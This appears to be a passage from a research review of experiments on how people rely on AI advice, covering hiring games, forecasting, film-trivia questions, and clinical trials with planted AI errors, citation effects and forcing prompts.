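The reanalysis compares different studies, so those with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. Berger and colleagues could track learning from case to case in three studies that had published the necessary data. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when the cases offered useful clues. Learning to follow the AI can eliminate the loss, but a person and the AI together will beat the AI alone only if the person also learns when to overrule it.

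Feedback is scarce in much professional work too. A pharmacist may never hear what happened to a patient after she approved a dose, so the experiments without feedback may resemble her job more than the ones with it.

### What people do with knowledge the AI lacks

Neither analysis separates the experiments in which people knew something that the AI did not. Researchers who study this private knowledge usually create it by showing participants a piece of information and hiding it from the AI.

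In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, 752 people could see a personality rating that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the researchers used a formula with some randomness to determine who should be hired. The formula gave personality the most weight (1.5), followed by experience (1.2) and education (1). Participants and the model had to infer the pattern from the same ten past decisions. Participants made each decision twice, before and after seeing the model's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents each time they were correct. They did not find out which decisions were correct.

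Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three displays. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation appeared. Another read a brief account of the model's reasoning. The third read a longer account with three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation. The reasoning appeared word by word, as it does in many chatbots.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI before seeing personality ratings | Agreed with the AI after seeing them | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
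|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Once people had the personality ratings, every group agreed with the model less often, evidently because they understood that it was missing something. But agreement fell less, and accuracy improved less, among those who read the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew, because it led them to trust the model even where they had better information.

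The design rules out some other explanations. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, so the model could not have shaped their first judgement of a candidate. People who read the brief version agreed with the model about as often as those who read the long one, so the amount of text probably didn't wear them down.

The differences in accuracy are harder to interpret because each gain is the accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus the accuracy on the first 20. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the model was worth following, which left less room for a gain later. Some of the 3.2-point gap between the first and third groups may therefore come from higher accuracy at the start. The agreement rates don't have this problem, and they show that people who had read the reasoning agreed with the model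 about 4 points more often when given the same personality ratings.

The researchers had also edited the reasoning so that every line of it supported the final recommendation. A model's unedited reasoning, with its expressions of uncertainty and false starts, might have been less persuasive.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied how people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's. People tend to take a weighted average and keep the weights the same from case to case, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not. This habit, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting, also keeps people from making full use of what they know.

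Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas each week, and the manager always settles halfway between its forecast and her own. In an ordinary week she predicts 140 and settles on 120, but the shop sells 100. The next week she knows about an outdoor festival and correctly predicts 200, but she settles on 150. She should have used the algorithm's forecast in the first week and her own in the second. In the mathematical model by Donahue and colleagues, fixed weights like hers rule out complementarity, meaning combined forecasts that are more accurate than either the person's or the algorithm's alone, whenever the algorithm is better on average.

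In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products, and this habit raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling people what information the algorithm used reduced the error by 25 percent. A third experiment encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's forecast only on the basis of information that they had and the algorithm didn't, which reduced the error by 34 percent.

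Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, reached a similar result with students and crowd workers. Predictions were more accurate when people gave only an adjustment for information the algorithm lacked than when they gave a complete forecast. A complete forecast also includes the random errors people make with data the algorithm already has. If a chatbot's standard dose is right, a pharmacist following this approach would start from that dose and work out only the change needed for the patient's kidneys.

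In these studies the person has to adapt to the algorithm, but designers can also adapt the algorithm to the person. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people and 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent in sales and 40 percent in communications. A rational person using either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76 percent of the time.

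The algorithms were simple rules that McLaughlin and Spiess wrote. The "predictive" rule recommended hiring any personality type in which at least half of all applicants were good, which made it as accurate as an algorithm could be without information about the job. The "complementary" rule left engineers out of the count, because participants already knew to hire them. The two rules differed only on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but most of those outside engineering were bad, so only the complementary rule recommended against hiring that type.

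Participants made the correct decision 69.5 percent of the time without advice and 76.2 percent of the time with the predictive rule, which would have done about as well on its own. With the complementary rule, they were correct 81.6 percent of the time, better than people alone or the best possible algorithm alone. The complementary rule helped participants more even though the predictive rule was more accurate by itself, a pattern also seen in Byun and Wilder's forecasts.

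Two other rules gave no recommendation for personality types where one would add little. With one of these rules, a perfectly rational participant would have made one mistake in 25. Actual participants were right 80.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the complementary rule, though the difference could be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when the advice follows a complicated rule.

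Participants generally used their private knowledge well, and were often right to override advice to reject an engineer. In this case they were completely certain, as Peng and colleagues' theorem requires for a safe override. By contrast, the personality rating in Chen and colleagues' experiment only changed the odds that a candidate was worth hiring. People may find it easier to keep relying on private knowledge when it settles the question than when they have to weigh it against the AI's advice.

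### Saying "I don't know"

People who know too little to judge an answer can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI advice makes them less willing to do so. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any unanswered.

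Some participants could ask Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. The researchers chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions, and the model almost always answered them wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44 and 3 percent.

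The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. The third experiment showed them a reminder of this with every question. The fourth did the same, but displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of only when people asked for it.

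| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. When consulting the model was optional, payment also led them to consult it less often. In the third experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on how often people declined, but found no evidence that it did.

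Under this payment rule, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI got 16 percent of the questions right and 76 percent wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent.

Without payment, people with access to the AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it. Some must therefore have accepted wrong answers to questions they could have got right alone, not only to questions they had no idea about. The researchers cannot tell how often people gave up an answer they already had in mind, because participants did not record one before seeing the advice. People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues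 describe similar findings by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

These experiments show what happens when a model answers despite a gap in its knowledge. They provide much less evidence about ordinary use, where a model may be right most of the time and answering more questions with its help would often be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the advice were usually correct.

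### Paid participants and invented tasks

Chen and colleagues, McLaughlin and Spiess, and Marcoccia and colleagues all recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. McLaughlin and Spiess turned away about 35 percent of the people who started their survey for failing a question about how the game worked. Of the 961 who then received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their own algorithm incorrectly. The differences between algorithms were stronger among people who understood the advice, and mostly too uncertain to interpret among those who did not. Professionals who know their tools well might therefore gain more from good advice than these averages suggest, but many professionals may not understand their tools either.

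The stakes were also small. If 10 cents an answer was enough to make people more accurate with AI, a pharmacist who could harm a patient or lose her licence might be even more careful. But she also has a queue of prescriptions to fill, and these experiments don't show whether the higher stakes or the time pressure would affect her more.

Private knowledge was unusually easy to recognise in the hiring experiments because Chen and colleagues gave participants a clearly labelled rating and trained them to use it. A pharmacist, by contrast, has to think of the patient's kidneys unprompted. The gains of 15 to 18 points show how much private knowledge can help once people have noticed it, but not how often they would notice it on their own.

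Participants also had no experience with the invented rules that decided which candidates were good. They learned them within minutes, from ten past decisions or a chart, whereas a pharmacist can draw on years of practice to notice that a dose looks wrong. Neither hiring experiment gave participants feedback, so Berger and colleagues' objection applies to both. People in the hiring and film experiments could override the AI but not correct it in conversation, and the results might differ if they could.

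## Trials in which professionals faced wrong AI answers

To find out how often professionals catch an AI system's mistakes, researchers need cases in which the system is wrong. They can wait for it to make mistakes, or they can insert some, which are known as planted errors. Researchers know exactly where each planted error is and can decide at random who sees it.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

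Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical sources. Half the doctors had recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

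Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

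These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors, nearly 29 points below the first group. Some doctors probably never saw the errors, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

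The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. It is also unclear whether the second group did worse than it would have done without AI. The course didn't make doctors immune to wrong advice, but since all of them took it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

Wrong advice may also change how carefully people look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists read breast X-rays with an AI tool. When the tool failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Their gaze also rested on the images less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less carefully. Explaining a recommendation may not prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues,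 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

People may react to bad advice from a colleague much as they do to bad advice from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

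### Counting corrections in dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that made its own mistakes. CORA searches medical guidelines and a textbook, and a language model answers from the passages it finds and cites them. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025 and hospitals can run on their own computers.

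Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions taken mostly from medical exams. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. They never learned which of CORA's answers were right.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, with 37 improving, 8 staying the same and 1 getting worse. The table breaks down all 736 decisions by whether the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were right. Chanda and colleagues report the two middle rows and the overall totals, and the other figures are calculated from these.

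| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The paper's separate figures for 192 of the questions imply the same accuracy. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone.

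The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, a correction rate of 34 percent. They ended up wrong on 67 of its 644 right answers, a harmful change rate of 10 percent. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is 76 percent, well below CORA's actual accuracy of 87.5 percent. The physicians got 36 fewer answers right than they would have by accepting every answer from CORA, a loss of about 5 percentage points.

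However, the physicians had answered before they saw the advice. In 61 of the 67 cases, they had answered wrongly and did not adopt CORA's right answer. In the other 6, they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. The harmful change rate therefore mostly reflects underreliance. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer first and then looks for faults might reject fewer right answers, but might also notice fewer wrong ones.

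The correction rate was low because the physicians knew the right answer to only 48 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, and they gave up that answer in 17 of those 48 cases. When both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt.

According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, an AI model outperformed 78 percent of the 227 radiologists in a randomised study of chest X-rays, on a common measure of accuracy. Yet giving radiologists the model's output did not improve their performance on average, again because they gave it too little weight.

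With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA scored 93 percent on a larger set of similar questions. At that accuracy, physicians who corrected every wrong answer would still lower the score if they ended up wrong on one in ten of the questions CORA got right. But Chanda and colleagues tested physicians only with Llama-4 Scout, and with a stronger model, physicians might correct wrong answers and abandon right ones at different rates.

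These were also exam questions, so the physicians had no patient and no private knowledge to add. The study measures how well they spotted false answers. Real consultations would give them more opportunities to improve on the system. No group answered twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

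| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted CORA's right answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer that no citation seemed to support, physicians almost always kept their own right answer. When a citation seemed to support the wrong one, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that would settle the question.

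The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent figure runs from 17 to 53 percent, though even its upper end is far below 92 percent. The cause is less certain because the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have rated them more generously.

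Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was still reasonable. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. Even in the 75 disagreements without apparent support, CORA was right in 50, while the physicians' final answers were right in 40. The physicians would have scored higher in these cases by always accepting CORA's answer, but they would have caught none of its errors.

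### Changes of mind in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first judged the images alone, then judged them again after a two-week break with an AI model's estimates. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors that the model itself had made.

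One method of DNA sequencing needs samples with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of 25 percent. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI's help. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Moving an estimate from 80 to 70 percent may make it much more accurate without changing any decision, while a small move from 26 to 24 percent can cross a threshold and make a right decision wrong. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the laboratory needs an accurate estimate or needs to know which side of a threshold the percentage is on.

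Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, which is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It therefore doesn't mean that pathologists resisted wrong advice 93 percent of the time. In the dermatology study, the 17 right answers that physicians gave up after CORA contradicted them were only 2 percent of all decisions, but 35 percent of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

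Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts made 19 harmful switches in each condition, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

### Whether experience protects people

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, although the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

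| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists rated cases almost equally well. When a suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still failed more than half the time. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases its AI system got right might not notice which of them depended on it.

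*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, found a similar pattern. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 both times. In the pathology study, too, experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by 0.06 from each of four experience bands to the next.

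Skill can have the opposite effect, though. Roy and colleagues cite research by Povyakalo and colleagues on an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. This may be partly because the best readers had more right judgements to lose.

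These findings are compatible if experience makes people better at resisting wrong suggestions and skilled people gain less from correct ones. None of the studies separates knowing the right answer from being willing to stand by it. Very experienced radiologists may have recognised more of the errors, or they may have been more willing to trust their own judgement.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

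*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied experts outside medicine. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and reasons from an AI judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the changes.

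The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of them, which meant rating their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also gave ratings this low to 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 percent for a gap of two points to 55 percent for a gap of four, where the lowest possible score replaced the highest or the reverse.

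By the researchers' definition, 80 of the 86 scores they had not altered were correct, or 93 percent. If experts caught the AI's own errors as often as the planted ones, they would flag about three errors and nine correct scores in every 100, so automatically rejecting every flagged score would mostly remove correct ones.

The experts revised their own scores in only 21 percent of ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. When the AI is wrong, keeping one's own score may be the right response, and the experts could do this because they had already written theirs down. If the AI score instead stands unless someone changes it, an expert who notices an error and does nothing lets it through.

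In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next, with risk estimates from an AI model. In 19.4 percent of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainees chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. A hospital that audited only the BI-RADS ratings would have missed these errors.

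### Whether people and models fail on the same cases

A doctor can correct a model's mistake only when the doctor does not make the same one. In the dermatology study, doctors answering alone were right on 73 percent of the questions that CORA got right, but on 52 percent of those it got wrong. If the doctors' errors had been independent of CORA's, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Both were wrong in 44, or 1.6 times as many.

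Some questions are hard for everyone, which may explain much of this overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Mistakes in an exam's answer key might also exaggerate the overlap, since a physician and a model that both answered correctly could be marked wrong.

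Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Zöller and colleagues (2025), cited by Amoei and colleagues, compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that errors differed more between physicians and models than between one model and another. A doctor may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would miss. But Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that breast lesions that were hard for radiologists to diagnose were also hard for AI.

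A model can also detect an error that a group of experts missed. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator said that DNA replicates during the first stage of meiosis, a type of cell division, but it replicates before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they did not know enough biology to judge. The experts were experienced teachers but not necessarily specialists in the subject of every video.

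Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, hospitals record their clinicians' unaided decisions on their own cases, run the model on the same information, and count the cases in which both were wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5 percent and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many.

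Such an audit would have to be very large. The paper's example sets a limit of 1.2 times the overlap expected from independent errors. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3 percent chance of establishing that the overlap was below this limit, and an audit of 20,000 cases only a 60 percent chance. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these counts for its own clinicians and a language model.

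### Planted errors and natural ones

If a system's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, planted errors may be easier to catch, because researchers can plant them in cases that almost any doctor would get right alone. Dong and colleagues kept only the errors that people could confirm from the video itself, not those that required outside knowledge. The 44 percent catch rate might well have been lower without that filter.

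Other features of these trials could make planted errors harder to catch. A researcher may write an unusually plausible mistake, and Dratsch and colleagues deliberately won the radiologists' trust before showing them any incorrect suggestions. Frequent errors might make people more suspicious, but it isn't clear how often participants noticed that anything was wrong.

The number of planted errors also affects whether AI appears to help or harm. Professionals usually do better with AI in trials where researchers don't alter its output. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75 percent of consultations with AI and 65 percent without it. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases. If each wrong recommendation caused a loss of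 about 29 points, as estimated above, the average loss was about 14 points. It would have been 1.4 points if one recommendation in 20 had been wrong.

The 14-point loss therefore poorly predicts what would happen with a more accurate system. Planted errors are better for measuring how people respond to a mistake, provided the planted mistakes resemble real ones. Trials with natural errors also measure how often mistakes occur and on which cases, but a good system makes few mistakes, so estimates of how well people catch them are imprecise.

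Natural errors also make it hard to separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not. Some of that gap may exist because the children the tool misdiagnosed were harder to diagnose anyway. Researchers can check this by recording what clinicians decide before they see the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did.

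### Who should answer first

A clinician who answers before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, but she may also cling to her own, as the physicians in the dermatology study did when CORA was right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's view. Their randomised trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4.

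*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts an earlier trial with the same kind of written cases, in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues thought a more structured exchange might improve on these results. In their trial, one group of physicians gave the case to the AI and could use it from the start. The other group first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI returned its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

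Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when it answered second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75 percent the second group scored before consulting the AI. Neither group outscored the AI alone, for which the paper reports 90 percent in one place and 87 percent in another, based on a sample of 30 answers.

The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and the next steps in care. On those parts, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they consulted the AI before answering rather than after (confidence interval 1.1 to 16 points). Consulting it after answering still helped, as physicians then improved on those parts in 52 cases and did worse in 12.

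Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but its second opinion was less independent than that suggests. Amoei and colleagues report that in a later analysis of 58 cases, the AI listed all of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. It may have been repeating some of the physicians' mistakes back to them.

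The trial planted no errors, and the AI alone scored so well that there were relatively few mistakes to catch, so the results can't show which order makes a clinician more likely to reject a wrong answer. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or at the same time as the AI, so that each can still catch the other's errors. A hospital that did this would also need to keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input, because in Everett and colleagues' trial, telling the model to work independently was not enough.

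## Experiments that prompt people to question the answer

So far, encouraging people to doubt an AI system's answers has not reliably improved their results. Some prompts lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but probably also lead them to reject some right ones, and general warnings seem to change little. The most promising result comes from a trial in which doctors saw a signal marking recommendations that looked suspect. The signal gave them information as well as a reason to be careful, so the trial doesn't show that doubt alone would have helped.

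A warning or a forced pause is meant to make users more careful with every answer. A list of sources makes an answer easier to check, and a red light marks a particular answer as doubtful. Most participants in these experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task, so the results are weaker evidence about domain experts.

### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice, into research on AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely weigh each AI recommendation on its merits and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which an explanation may simply improve. A forced pause should give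 people time to form their own answer and compare it with the system's.

The researchers tested this with 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers designed it to miss the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

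Each participant worked with two of the designs. Some designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The others added one of three forcing steps, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
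| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, people who went through these steps found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who used the AI without them, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, the steps hardly changed accuracy.

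Buçinca and colleagues' averages suggest that underreliance rose with forcing steps, though they did not measure it. People who saw only explanations chose correctly on 56 percent of all meals. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, this implies that they chose correctly on about 72 percent of the meals the AI got right. With forcing steps, the figure was about 67 percent. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded and statistically adjusted averages.

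On these figures, forcing steps raised the correction rate by 19 points and the harmful change rate by about 5, a ratio of nearly 4. The break-even ratio is 3 when the AI is 75 percent accurate, so forcing steps improved people's accuracy very slightly. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was 95 percent accurate, forcing steps would lower their accuracy by almost 4 points.

The steps also take time and patience. A pharmacist who waited 30 seconds for each of 120 answers a day would lose an hour. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Across the designs, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A designer who picked the version users preferred might therefore let more errors through.

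Forcing steps also helped some people more than others. Among participants who said they enjoyed mental effort, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Paying people for accuracy can supply some of the missing motivation. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, it made people with AI more accurate.

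Choosing an ingredient is much simpler than reviewing a document written by a chatbot. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on AI-assisted writing with 214 people in July and August 2025. For each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews, participants saw a plan and a draft produced by GPT-4o. The plan listed the model's proposed steps, so a user could in principle spot a misunderstanding before reading the whole draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors.

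One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth had no forcing step. Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the what-if questions, and the difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one. Neither kind of question detectably changed overreliance compared with no forcing step. Underreliance was highest in the group without a forcing step, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

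Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions as the most effective design, but their comparison shows only that these questions did better than the what-if questions, not that they did better than asking no questions. Asking both kinds of question had no clear advantage either.

A second analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it found that the assumptions group had less than half the odds of judging the AI's work accurately, compared with the group that had no forcing step (an odds ratio of 0.45). Yet in the unadjusted figures the assumptions group was the most accurate of the four. Planted errors are also associated with higher accuracy in the adjusted analysis but lower accuracy in the unadjusted figures. Since both results are reversed, the analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate judgements.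 If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions. As published, the paper gives little reason for confidence either way.

Participants did not find any of the steps especially tiring, and average mental workload was similar in all four groups. They rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though the people who answered those questions accepted more faulty work than the others.

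### Warnings and lessons about a model's mistakes

General warnings remind users that an AI system makes mistakes without identifying them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice plausible but false statements from AI systems, and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard message that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which made no detectable difference to how much of its diagnostic advice they took. In another, Spearing and colleagues found that prompts about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

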